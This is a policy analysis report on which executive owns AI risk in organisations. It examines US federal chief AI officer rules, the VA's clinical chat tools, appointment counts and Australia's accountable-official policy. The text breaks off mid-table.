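# Which Executive Owns AI Risk, and How the Choice Shapes What Risks Get Noticed

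## What it means to own AI risk, and the claim to be tested

To own AI risk in an organisation is to be responsible for the harm that an AI system might cause. A hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot, or a bank that uses software to screen loan applications, takes on some chance of errors, data leaks, unfairness and legal trouble. Someone has to decide whether that chance is acceptable, what to do about it first, and when to switch the system off. Companies that build AI face the same decisions, sometimes with much more at stake.

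Companies have no settled custom for which executive should own AI risk. Candidates include the head of information technology, a chief AI officer, a risk officer, the top lawyer and the manager whose department will use the system. In a survey of corporate security chiefs covered by Hinton (2026) in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, some said that no single executive was accountable for governing AI at their company. Among the rest, the owner's title varied with the size of the firm. *The State of AI Governance 2026* (Schellman, 2026), published by a firm that sells assurance services, reports that most organisations can name an owner, but that the ownership is narrow and the person who approved a purchase may also bear the liability.

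The choice of who owns AI risk may partly determine which risks anyone notices, as well as who gets blamed. An executive trained in network security and one trained in discrimination law could look at the same hiring tool and worry about different things. This raises the suspicion that owners from technology departments will predictably reduce AI risk to security and legal compliance. Testing that claim requires defining "owner", because people use the word for at least four different jobs.

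### Four jobs under one word

ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary for risk management, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk", as quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry. The definition requires both accountability and authority, which organisations often give to different people. Everyday talk of owning AI risk also includes two separate jobs, carrying out a policy and doing an assessment.

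Authority to approve is the power to let a system run, attach conditions or refuse. For government information systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the person with this authority an *authorizing official*, someone who can formally take responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision to go ahead with knowledge of the remaining risk.

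Being accountable for harm means answering for it afterwards to a board, a court, an inspector or the public. The person held accountable can be someone who never had the power to say no. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) raises the concern that security chiefs could be blamed for incidents they had no means of preventing.

The duty to carry out a policy is more administrative. Its holder makes sure that the organisation keeps a register of its AI systems, trains its staff and files its reports, and may do this well without deciding anything about any particular system. Finally, assessment means testing the system, asking its users, considering who could get hurt and writing up the result. Whoever approves the system depends heavily on what the assessors looked for.

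A risk owner in the full sense has the authority to decide how to treat a risk and whether to accept the risk that remains, and answers for that decision. Many organisations have no such person, even when people are doing all four jobs.

For example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a public health service for former soldiers, gave clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. The department's inspector general examined the arrangement in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) and found that 79 of the 135 prompts staff had shared through an internal application were clinical, and most of those were for drafting medical notes.

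Responsibility for these tools lay in several places:

- On approval, VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical.
- The duty to carry out federal AI policy fell largely to the chief AI officer, whose team sat in the IT office. That team coordinated health AI with a separate National AI Institute, without any formal governance relationship between the two.
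- On accountability, leaders likened the tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of the user, which leaves the individual clinician to answer for a bad note. The inspector general addressed all three recommendations to somebody else again, the Under Secretary for Health.
- For assessment, VA had a National Center for Patient Safety, but the AI leaders did not coordinate with it when they fielded the tools.

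VA had not classed the chat tools as "high-impact", the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. They therefore did not undergo the testing and impact assessment that the label requires. VA had, however, applied the label to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to clinic visits and drafts the notes. The inspectors also searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. That is weak evidence of safety, since the system had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify records written with AI.

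VA seems to have drifted into this division of labour, but other organisations divide the jobs on purpose. Australian federal guidance names an assessing officer, an approving officer and an accountable use case owner, alongside the agency's accountable official for AI policy (Digital Transformation Agency, *Basic information*). The consultancy Deloitte recommends a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for each significant use of AI, with a map of who can approve or pause the system. It still wants one person accountable for the outcome.

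A title alone may not reveal which job its holder has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers, found Anthropic's policy unclear on whether its Responsible Scaling Officer owns the company's AI risks or advises those who do. Answers to the survey question "who owns AI risk?" have the same problem, because two respondents may have different jobs in mind.

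### The candidates

The chief information officer (CIO) runs an organisation's information technology. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), which covers security and privacy risk, makes the CIO responsible for funding the security programme and ensuring that each system has an approved security plan and an authorisation to operate. Most AI arrives as software, so it tends to reach the CIO even if nobody planned it that way.

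The chief information security officer (CISO) protects systems and data from attack, leakage and loss. In NIST's scheme, the CIO appoints the CISO, who advises on whether the risk of running a system is acceptable, and the authorizing official then decides.

The chief AI officer (CAIO) leads an organisation's use of AI. The CAIO's risk duties differ between regimes, and the same person may have to both promote AI and police it. Some CAIOs are dual-hatted, meaning they do the job in addition to a main role, such as chief information officer (CIO).

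The chief risk officer (CRO) runs an organisation-wide process for measuring, limiting and reporting all kinds of risk. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a "three lines of defence" arrangement, in which the research team manages the risks of what it builds, the CRO's team oversees the researchers, and internal audit checks the whole arrangement. The CRO's team reports to the board, while the researchers report to the chief executive, so the CRO has some independence from the people who want to launch.

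The general counsel is the organisation's most senior lawyer and advises on what the law requires and what a dispute might cost. The same profile lists the legal and compliance team, like the CRO, as overseers.

A privacy officer or civil rights officer first considers the people a system describes or judges. NIST has the senior privacy official review the file on a system that processes personal information, and the authorizing official then decides whether to accept the risk.

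The head of the business unit runs the service that will use the AI, such as a claims department or a hospital ward. This manager is likely to know best how a wrong answer would harm a customer or patient, but often also has the most to gain from switching the system on.

### Kinds of risk, and what counts as narrowing

Whether an owner sees AI risk narrowly depends on what there is to see. Six kinds of risk cover most of it:

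- Security: someone attacks the system, steals data through it, or tricks it into acting against its operator.
- Legal compliance: the organisation breaks a law, a regulation or a contract by using the system, whether or not anybody gets hurt.
- Accuracy and reliability: the system gives wrong answers or stops working. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation with a hallucination rate (the rate of invented content presented as fact) of 1.5%. The study rated 44% of those inventions as major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or care if nobody corrected them.
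- Unfair treatment and loss of rights: the system serves some groups worse than others, or people lose a job, a benefit or their liberty without a real chance to contest the decision.
- Effects on staff and the organisation: employees lose skills, lean on the system too much or find their jobs changed for the worse, or the organisation comes to depend on a supplier it cannot leave.
- Severe misuse or loss of control: someone uses a powerful system to do harm on a large scale, or the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it.

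The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses three broader groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Those groups suit a discussion of where harm comes from, but we need finer divisions to ask which executive would notice it. A stolen database and a wrongly refused pension may both start with a malfunction but reach different executives.

The six kinds of risk overlap, which makes them hard to count. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants treats people unfairly and may also break the law. A lawyer might log this as a compliance risk and respond by changing the supplier's contract. The risk register would then list the problem as handled, even though older applicants still got low scores. The evidence therefore has to include what the organisation did about a risk as well as how the register labelled it.

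Narrowing means recording and treating mostly security and legal compliance risks when a broader group examining the same system would find other risks that would have changed the decision or the safeguards. The extra risks must meet that condition because a larger group will nearly always produce a longer list, and some of the additions will be trivial. A short list of security risks is not a sign of narrowing if the system is a spam filter and security is most of what can go wrong. If an owner records a risk of unfair treatment, weighs it and decides to go ahead, that is risk acceptance rather than narrowing, even if the decision is bad, because the owner considered the risk.

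### The argument in steps

The suspicion about technology executives can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rules leave the choice of risk owner open, and organisations mostly pick technology executives.
2. Each profession's methods detect some kinds of risk better than others.
3. People notice what their profession has taught them to notice.
4. The owner's view becomes the organisation's view.

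Therefore AI risk narrows toward security and legal compliance.

Premise 1 would fail if the law in some major jurisdiction named a particular executive or ruled out technology executives. It would also fail if appointment records and surveys showed that business heads, risk officers and lawyers own AI risk about as often as CIOs. Counting owners is harder because different people can hold the four jobs. If the CIO carries out the AI policy at most organisations while the head of each business unit accepts the risk of each system, a survey might well report that technology executives own AI risk, even though the people making the decisions have other backgrounds. Titles can also mislead, since a chief AI officer may have trained as a doctor or a lawyer.

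Premise 2 is about tools, not the people who use them. It would be in doubt if a standard security review found the hiring tool's bias against older applicants about as often as a fairness test did. It would also be much weaker if the professions had already adopted one another's methods, so that a CISO and a privacy officer now used much the same checklist.

Premise 3 concerns the professional lens, meaning the habits, tools and measures of success that people get from their training and job and use to decide what counts as a risk. The natural test is to give managers from different functions the same case and ask what is wrong. It would count against the premise if their answers were similar, or if the differences disappeared once the managers had a prompt or a reason to look harder. If their answers depended on their current job and had little to do with their training, the premise would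 need rewording. The remedy would also change, because an organisation could rewrite the executive's duties instead of appointing someone else.

Premise 4 links what the owner notices to what the organisation records and guards against. Cases where other people could put a risk on the register, or block a system, despite the owner's indifference would count against it. A compulsory form with questions about rights and safety might have the same effect, if staff answered it seriously. The premise could also fail in a less reassuring way, if business units bought and used AI while ignoring the owner.

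The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. As a rough illustration, if each premise held independently in four out of five organisations, all four would hold in only about two out of five, which is too few to support the word "predictably".

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. Technology executives with a technologist's lens might narrow AI risk toward security, and perhaps toward keeping systems running, but it is less clear why they would narrow it toward legal compliance. In Deloitte's 2026 survey of 662 senior technology leaders, only 11% named legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to achieving their objectives. The question was about those leaders' own goals, so the result is at best a hint about how they judge risk. The compliance half of the conclusion needs a further reason. One possible reason is that IT departments already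 work under mandatory controls and treat AI as one more thing to certify.

Even a clear finding of narrowing would not show that the risk owner's profession caused it. People in VA's IT office had noticed the risk well before the inspectors arrived, and the office had warned in a 2023 bulletin that generative AI could seriously harm veterans' privacy and safety. One VA AI leader explained the light oversight by pointing to guidance to minimise bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG found that view consistent with federal policy, but judged that the same policy also called for stronger safeguards. A doctor or a civil rights lawyer in the same post, under the same instructions, might have done much the same. To separate the effect of profession from the effect of instructions, one would want to compare organisations that have the same rules and similar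 AI systems but risk owners from different professions.

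## US federal agencies: chief AI officers and who was given the job

Comparing US federal agencies comes close to separating the effect of a risk owner's profession from the effect of instructions, because the agencies all follow the same AI rules but each agency head chooses the official who applies them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued these rules under President Biden in 2024 and rewrote them under President Trump in 2025. Both versions required every agency to have a chief AI officer (CAIO).

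Under the current rules, the CAIO runs the process for finding and recording AI risks, but OMB would prefer that an official closer to the work accept them. The CAIO therefore mostly does not own the agency's AI risk, and a count of who holds the title only partly shows who does.

### The 2024 memo

The first version was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10. It gave agencies 60 days to name a CAIO, who had primary responsibility for carrying out the memo on the agency head's behalf. OMB also required the 24 large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act (the CFO Act agencies) to make coordination, innovation and risk management for AI specifically, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general", a primary role of the CAIO. An agency could still appoint its CIO, who would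 then hold a second job that OMB had defined as separate from general IT work.

The CAIO had substantial responsibility for risk, which included running a programme to identify and manage AI risks, carrying out risk assessments where necessary, and working with privacy and civil rights officials to find the systems that affected people's rights. At the time, OMB required minimum safeguards for two categories of AI, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". For rights-impacting systems, agencies also had to check whether the AI performed worse for some demographic groups and consult the communities it affected.

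OMB listed purposes for which it presumed that AI was safety-impacting or rights-impacting. Only the CAIO could decide that a system used for one of these purposes belonged in neither category and could skip the safeguards. The decision required a documented risk assessment of that system in its particular setting. The CAIO could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

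In M-24-10, OMB told agencies to enforce the AI safeguards through existing mechanisms wherever possible, such as the authorisation to operate, the formal approval that every federal information system needs. Someone independent of the developers had to check that a system's benefits outweighed its risks, and that check had to feed into a release process, again such as the authorisation to operate. In practice, a review of people's rights could become one more item in an IT approval, despite the effort to keep AI apart from IT.

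### The 2025 memo

OMB rescinded M-24-10 in April 2025 and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies still need a CAIO, but now to "champion their agency's AI goals", and the first listed duty is to promote responsible innovation and adoption across the agency. OMB dropped the line that distinguished the CAIO's work from data and IT in general, along with the duty to promote equity in AI governance. It also lowered the minimum rank for CAIOs at smaller agencies by one grade.

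Outside readers disagreed about how much had changed. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* described the guidance as similar to what came before. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* quoted an analyst, Anex-Reis, who had found more overlap than expected and thought agencies would find a single "high-impact" category easier to work with than the previous two. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, saw a shift from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance", in which risk management becomes a guardrail within a push to deploy AI.

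Each reading fits a different part of the text. Most of the safeguards remain, including testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring and a way for people harmed by a decision to get human review. The job description of the official who oversees those safeguards changed much more. It probably affects what the official notices at least as much as the safeguards do, because it defines which part of a busy official's work counts as success.

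M-25-21 defines risk broadly, to include risks to the "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, or lawfulness" of a decision or action that results from using AI. The definition leaves out the privacy and security of the data that goes into a model. OMB also lists seven factors that can create or worsen these risks, such as inaccurate outputs, discriminatory outputs and the use of AI for a task it does badly. Only one of the seven involves deliberate manipulation of the system. A CAIO who treated AI risk as mainly a security problem would depart from OMB's definition.

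An IT department could still read parts of the text as describing the kinds of risk it already handles. Every CFO Act agency must publish an AI strategy that includes a plan for managing AI risks, and the only examples OMB gives there are information security and privacy.

OMB does not appear to have changed the post since. Its next major AI memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers what agencies must put in their contracts for large language models, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it. New rules may still come from a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta wrote in October, in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), that the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

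### What the CAIO can decide

An agency head may appoint an existing official, such as the CIO, chief data officer or chief technology officer, as chief AI officer (CAIO), "provided that individual has significant expertise in AI". OMB does not define significant expertise, but it requires the CAIO to be senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's leadership, including the deputy secretary, who is usually a department's second in command.

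The CAIO keeps the inventory of AI use cases. Most agencies must update theirs at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The CAIO also sets up the process for deciding which of those uses are high-impact. A use can still be high-impact even if a person checks the output.

OMB presumes that 15 kinds of AI use, from medical diagnosis to screening job applicants, are high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The procedure for overriding that presumption has changed since 2024. Now "an appropriate agency official" can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact, but must explain why in writing and notify the CAIO. The CAIO may revisit the decision at any time and declare the use high-impact.

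This seemingly small procedural change means that, in 2025, the safeguards stay off if the CAIO does nothing. In 2024 they stayed on in that case, because only the CAIO could lift the presumption.

These decisions can also face pressure from outside the agency. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets human resources policy for the civil service, told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A CAIO could still classify a particular hiring tool as high-impact, but would be contradicting the government's personnel experts.

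A pilot project needs the CAIO's certification. Once certified, it is exempt from the minimum safeguards as long as it stays limited in scale and duration, lets people opt in or out where possible, and applies the safeguards where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so the CAIO has considerable discretion.

The CAIO can also waive one or more of the safeguards for a specific high-impact system. To do so, the CAIO must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that meeting the requirement would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The CAIO must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, track it centrally and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The waiver power is the only one OMB expressly forbids CAIOs to delegate. It is also the closest the CAIO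 comes to fully owning risk, since the same person decides to do without a safeguard and has to justify that decision.

All of this takes staff. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, examined agencies' 2025 budget requests, made under the earlier memo. About 65% of agencies requested no money specifically for AI initiatives. Those that did request money sought an average of $270,000 to run the CAIO's office, excluding the Department of Defense, which proposed $435 million for its combined digital and AI chief. The Department of Commerce called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. An office with one or two people is unlikely to re-examine many of the decisions sent to it, whatever its head's profession.

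### Who accepts the risk

Under a paragraph of OMB's 2025 memo that discussions of the CAIO often miss, agencies must enable "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to identify, assess, mitigate and accept the risk of AI use cases. A footnote encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the mission outcome, which would usually mean the people who run the service. Another footnote keeps this process separate from the authorisation of information systems.

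Suppose that a benefits agency wants to use AI to flag claims as possibly fraudulent, a purpose on OMB's list. The process would run roughly like this:

1. The benefits office reports the use case and the CAIO adds it to the inventory.
2. The office accepts the high-impact label, or else explains in writing why the tool falls outside the definition. The CAIO can overrule that explanation.
3. The project team tests the tool and writes an impact assessment. It covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, the schedule for reassessment, and the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
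4. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the tool looks for concerns and gaps.
5. The official accepting the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment.
6. Separately, an authorizing official decides whether the information system itself may operate.

The CAIO has set up much of this process, but it doesn't require the CAIO's signature. The head of the benefits programme is the natural person to sign, and may have spent a career in social services. If agencies work this way, a technologist's view of risk shapes the forms and tracking, but someone with a different background makes the decision.

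The arrangement makes sense because the head of a benefits programme is better placed than a CIO to know what happens to a family whose payment stops by mistake. The weakness is that the same person may badly want the tool. OMB addresses this with the independent reviewer, whose comments must go into the file and reach the person who signs. But the reviewer has no veto, so the person who signs can go ahead anyway.

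It is hard to tell how far agencies follow the arrangement. OMB only encourages them to pick officials accountable for the mission, and "lowest appropriate level" is open to interpretation. The arrangement works best for a tool with one purpose and one responsible office. A general-purpose chatbot for all staff has no single mission outcome, so the IT office that supplies it might plausibly be the lowest appropriate level. Something like this seems to have happened with VA's clinical chat tools, where an AI leader used nearly the same phrase to defend light oversight.

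In its 2024 memo, OMB set the CAIO apart from IT but encouraged agencies to run AI safeguards through the authorisation process for IT systems. In its 2025 memo, OMB no longer insisted on that distinction for the CAIO, but it separated the acceptance of AI risk from IT authorisation. Although the 2025 memo promotes AI adoption more strongly, on paper it gives IT officials less of a claim to own AI risk.

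M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the names of the officials who sign to accept AI risk. Outsiders can count chief AI officers with some effort, but they cannot easily count the officials who accept risk. This is a large part of why the evidence on federal "owners" of AI risk only covers who holds the chief AI officer title.

### The governance board

Each CFO Act agency must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent chairs it, and the CAIO is vice-chair. Under the 2025 memo, the board always includes the agency's lawyers, its privacy, civil liberties and civil rights officials, the budget and statistics offices, and the people in charge of data, IT and cybersecurity. Others join only when their work is relevant, including procurement, human resources, programme evaluation, customer experience, agency management, and the officials putting AI to use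 in the agency's programme offices.

The 2024 list had no such second tier. All of those offices had a permanent place, as did one for equity, and OMB suggested that agencies consider inviting the inspector general's office too. The programme offices now have a guaranteed seat only when someone judges them relevant, which is a little strange because OMB would now like most risk acceptance to happen in those offices.

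Even the shorter list is a mixed group in which technologists would be a minority. OMB gives the board the general task of coordinating and governing AI issues, but no explicit vote on individual systems. Wang and colleagues read the 42 compliance plans that agencies had published by October 2024 and found that 37 mentioned a governance body, including the plans of all 24 CFO Act agencies. The existence of these bodies doesn't show whether their mix of members changes what an agency notices.

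Agencies with the same rules and this kind of board still guarded against different risks. The Social Security Administration blocked most staff from using outside generative AI services to prevent the disclosure of sensitive data. The State Department required a person to review all generative AI output for accuracy and appropriateness, whoever the audience. The first measure addresses a security risk and the second mostly an accuracy risk. The agencies also do very different work, so two policies cannot show that the professions of the people in charge made the difference, but they do suggest that federal rules leave enough room for the choice of owner to matter.

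### Who got the job

Wang and colleagues made the fullest count, searching for chief AI officers at 266 federal agencies using public information up to 20 October 2024. Only 80 agencies had disclosed one, but these included every CFO Act agency and nine of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Of the 80 officials, 71 also held another post. About 23 (29%) were CIOs and about 12 (15%) were chief data officers.

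Those two posts account for less than half of the appointments, a smaller share than one would expect from the suspicion about technology executives. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that most appointees had substantial experience in IT, cybersecurity or data governance, and that 45 of the 80 had identifiable technology experience outside government. Far fewer had worked specifically on AI. One CAIO told the researchers that even the council where CAIOs meet knew too little about AI.

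Federal CAIOs are more likely to have a technology job than a technical education. Of the 66 whose first degrees the researchers could trace, 34 had studied business, social science, the humanities or another field outside science and engineering, and 32 had studied a scientific or technical subject. The researchers found no information for the other 14. Three CAIOs held doctorates in computer science and three held law degrees. The group therefore leans clearly toward technology if the professional lens comes from the current job, but is mixed if it comes from training. With so few lawyers, a tendency to reduce AI risk to legal compliance could hardly come from legal training.

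CAIOs said in interviews that agencies chose insiders because deadlines were short, budgets were small, and existing officials already knew the agency's systems and data. Some at larger agencies saw the value of a full-time post, because questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press left little time for broader work. Taka Ariga, who once held three roles at the Office of Personnel Management, including CAIO, made a similar complaint in GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, saying that responsibilities multiplied without any more time to handle them. Lack of time is therefore another possible explanation for narrow attention. A CIO who also serves as CAIO might overlook a risk of unfair treatment because they are too busy, in which case a lawyer with two roles would have missed it too.

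The government stopped publishing its list of CAIOs after the change of administration. FedScoop's 2025 article *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* partly rebuilt it, identifying 17 of the roughly two dozen officials on the Chief AI Officers Council, which coordinates federal AI work. Five were also CIOs, five held data leadership posts and three were chief technology officers. The Justice and Interior Departments declined to name their CAIOs, and four other agencies did not respond. Thirteen of the 17 were therefore technology or data executives, but the missing agencies include some, such as Justice and Homeland Security, whose use of AI can lead to people being detained.

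The other four either seemed to be working only as CAIO or held more unusual combinations of roles. At the Treasury, Paras Malik was also counsellor to the secretary. At the Department of Energy, Conner Prochaska was also the nominee to lead the department's advanced research agency. The Department of Health and Human Services had a Yale undergraduate as acting CAIO for a while before its CIO, Clark Minor, took over.

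A GovCIO Media & Research survey of senior technology posts, updated on 21 July 2026, found that at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments had someone holding more than one such post, though not always the AI one. It names eight department CAIOs with second jobs. Minor at Health and Human Services, Antoine McCord at Homeland Security, Mangala Kuppa at Labor and Eric Sidle at Housing and Urban Development were also CIOs. Christopher Alvares at Agriculture was also chief data officer, and Amy Ritualo at State was acting chief data and AI officer. Kimberly McManus at Veterans Affairs was acting CAIO and deputy chief technology officer, and Malik was still at the Treasury.

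The Housing entry went out of date almost immediately. Sidle left in July to become CIO of the Interior Department, and David Julian, a former electric vehicle engineer, has since taken over as Housing's CIO, according to FedScoop's *HUD officially elevates former EV engineer David Julian to CIO* (2026).

| Source | Date | CAIOs counted | Also CIO | Also data chief | Also technology chief | Other or no second post |
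|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | October 2024 | 80 | 29% | 15% | not given separately | 56%, including technology chiefs |
| FedScoop | 2025 | 17 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GovCIO Media & Research | July 2026 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 (deputy) | 1 |

The rows come from different samples, so they do not form a trend. The Stanford count includes many small agencies, while FedScoop looked only at council members, who mostly come from large ones. GovCIO looked for people with several jobs, so none of the eight it found could have been a full-time CAIO. GovCIO also cites a survey in which 30% of responding federal data chiefs said they had served as CAIO in 2025, but only about 23 of the 189 people contacted (12%) responded.

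The same pattern appears at the top of the government. The CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* page lists the federal Chief AI Officer as the council's chair and the federal CIO, Gregory Barbaccia, as its leader. *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an OMB spokesperson calling him "Federal CIO and Chief AI Officer." Barbaccia has since returned to the software company Palantir. Carter Farmer, CIO of the Environmental Protection Agency, is reportedly the choice for the next federal CIO, according to FedScoop's *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (2026).

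Farmer's public remarks suggest that an official's title only partly predicts which risks they raise. Some of the remarks are what one would expect from an IT chief, such as the worry that staff without approved tools will turn to public ones. But Farmer has also raised concerns about accuracy and whether AI suits the task, supporting expert review of AI outputs and warning that people reach for AI before asking whether the problem needs it.

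The federal record fairly strongly supports the argument's first premise, that rules leave the choice open and organisations mostly pick technology executives, if "owner" means the CAIO. OMB names the CIO as an acceptable choice but doesn't require it, and most large agencies whose appointments are public chose someone from technology or data. The record supports the premise much less if "owner" means the person who accepts the risk of a particular system.

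### Did the new administration choose different people?

Denford and colleagues compared 17 council members from the Biden years with nine from the Trump years, and argue that the two administrations chose different kinds of people. They describe the Biden-era members as having a wide mix of backgrounds in policy, science, health, budgeting and law, and the Trump-era members as leaning toward cybersecurity, data and running large systems. In their data, 89% of the Trump-era members had come from another government job, against 19% of the Biden-era members. They expect legal and oversight officials to lose influence as a result, including over the pace of deployment.

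If that were right, it would show the government's AI leadership shifting toward security specialists just as its instructions shifted toward adoption. But the membership list is weak evidence. The CAIO Council lists 21 member agencies, so nine people are less than half of the current council, and replacing one of the nine could change a percentage by 11 points.

The list also includes two secretaries of state, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, and Shalanda Young, the OMB director who signed M-24-10. Their inclusion is puzzling because they are heads of departments and offices, not the officials who ran AI programmes within them. The list omits Malik, Prochaska and Minor, whom FedScoop identified as Trump-era CAIOs.

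Several officials served under both presidents, but the study puts each of them in only one group. Alvares and Brian Epley of Commerce are in the Trump-era group and Charles Worthington of Veterans Affairs is in the Biden-era group, although FedScoop found that all three kept the post when the administration changed. Kuppa appears only in the Biden-era group but was still Labor's CAIO in July 2026. Moving a few of these officials to the other group would change the comparison.

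Denford and colleagues classified Biden-era members by the job they held before joining the council and Trump-era members by their current job, which may explain part of the contrast. Their finding that only 19% of Biden-era members came from government is also hard to reconcile with the Stanford study, which found that nearly all of the CAIOs had significant federal experience and that only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside. The two studies cover different sets of people, but the overlap should be large.

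FedScoop's roster is also incomplete, but it is larger and consists of people whom reporters had confirmed in the job. Based on that roster, CAIOs' second jobs were generally in technology or data under both Biden and Trump. A later Brookings study of 27 former officials, *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, is consistent with this, as it found that the post mostly reinforced the careers people already had. OMB's instructions clearly changed between the two memos, but a change in the kind of person who carries them out has yet to be shown.

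## Australian agencies: accountable officials and chief AI officers

The US government expects each agency's CAIO both to promote AI and to run the process for catching its risks. The Australian government splits that work between two posts. An accountable official (AO) makes sure the agency follows the government's AI policy, and a CAIO presses the agency to use more AI. Since December 2025 the policy has also called for an accountable owner for each significant use case.

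Agencies may appoint technologists to all of these roles, but the Department of Finance has warned them in writing that an IT chief who becomes chief AI officer might overlook the human side of AI. That warning is close to the claim this report tests, that the choice of executive shapes which risks get noticed.

### The accountable official

The first version of Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* applied from September 2024. Agencies had 90 days to designate one or more accountable officials (AOs), and until 28 February 2025 to publish a transparency statement explaining how they use AI. The *Standard for accountable officials*, published by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) in 2024, required AOs to carry out the policy, report new high-risk uses to the DTA, act as their agency's contact on AI, take part in cross-government meetings and keep up with changes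 to the rules.

The DTA wrote that the policy "does not make AOs responsible for the agency's AI use cases", although an agency could add to the AO's duties. The AO of 2024 therefore had only the administrative job among the four that people call owning AI risk. The DTA wanted reports of high-risk uses so that it could keep an overview and help develop safeguards, and told agencies that it did not mean to prevent them from going ahead with those uses.

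Agencies could give the job to one person, to the chair of a committee or to several executives together. The DTA listed the CIO, chief technology officer and chief data officer as examples of suitable existing roles. It added that carrying out the policy is "not solely focused on technology", so accountable officials could also come from business or policy areas. The examples may well have had more influence than this remark, since an agency with 90 days to fill the post could choose a role from the list.

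In *The three questions agencies must ask themselves to use AI responsibly*, Gould and O'Brien wrote that an agency appointing an AO could look for a good project manager to keep the policy on schedule, or for a leader who could bring the rest of the organisation along. They wanted the AO to begin by auditing how staff already used AI, including tools they had adopted on their own. An AO who did this would learn much more about the agency's risks than the written duties require.

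### An owner for each use case

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025. The accompanying *Standard for accountability*, from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), gives the AO nearly the same duties but drops the sentence saying that the AO is not responsible for use cases. The DTA gave that responsibility to accountable use case owners rather than to the AO. Every use case within the policy's scope must have such an owner, whom the agency registers with the AO.

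The national audit office, ANAO, lists the conditions that bring a use case into scope. Any one of them is enough:

- The use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups.
- The AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of them.
- The public might interact with the AI directly, or feel significant effects from it, without human review.
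- The agency designed the AI to use personal, sensitive or security classified information.
- The DTA has directed that the use carries elevated risk.

These conditions cover more than the US definition of high-impact AI. They include tools that materially influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, and systems that merely handle personal data.

The use case owner must carry out an impact assessment, monitor the system and revisit the assessment when required. Extra duties apply if the risk before any safeguards (the inherent risk) is high. An agency can split the role between its business and technology areas, and the DTA recommends involving the technology area and considering shared accountability. Owners can delegate the work. The owner of a high-risk use case must be able to identify and manage its risks, while other owners only need access to someone with the right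 skills.

This owner is closer than the accountable official to being a full risk owner, but may still lack authority because a separate approving officer can decide whether to go ahead.

Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to set up the new arrangements for use cases, including an internal register that they must share with the DTA every six months. The register must include the owner's name, the inherent risk rating and the residual rating, which is the risk left after safeguards. It doesn't have to include the kind of risk that produced the rating. The closest field records the condition that brought the use case into scope, so a "medium" for possible data leaks and a "medium" for unfair decisions could look much the same to the DTA.

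### The chief AI officer and the "tech-first" warning

The government's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service*, released in November 2025, created the second post by requiring every agency to name an existing senior leader as chief AI officer (CAIO) by July 2026. The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack to help agencies choose, describes the job as driving adoption and championing change. Finance wanted curious, persistent and influential people. They did not have to be technical experts, but they needed to be comfortable dealing with CIOs and security chiefs.

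The pack compares five places an agency might look for its CAIO:

| Existing role | What the person would bring | What Finance feared |
|---|---|---|
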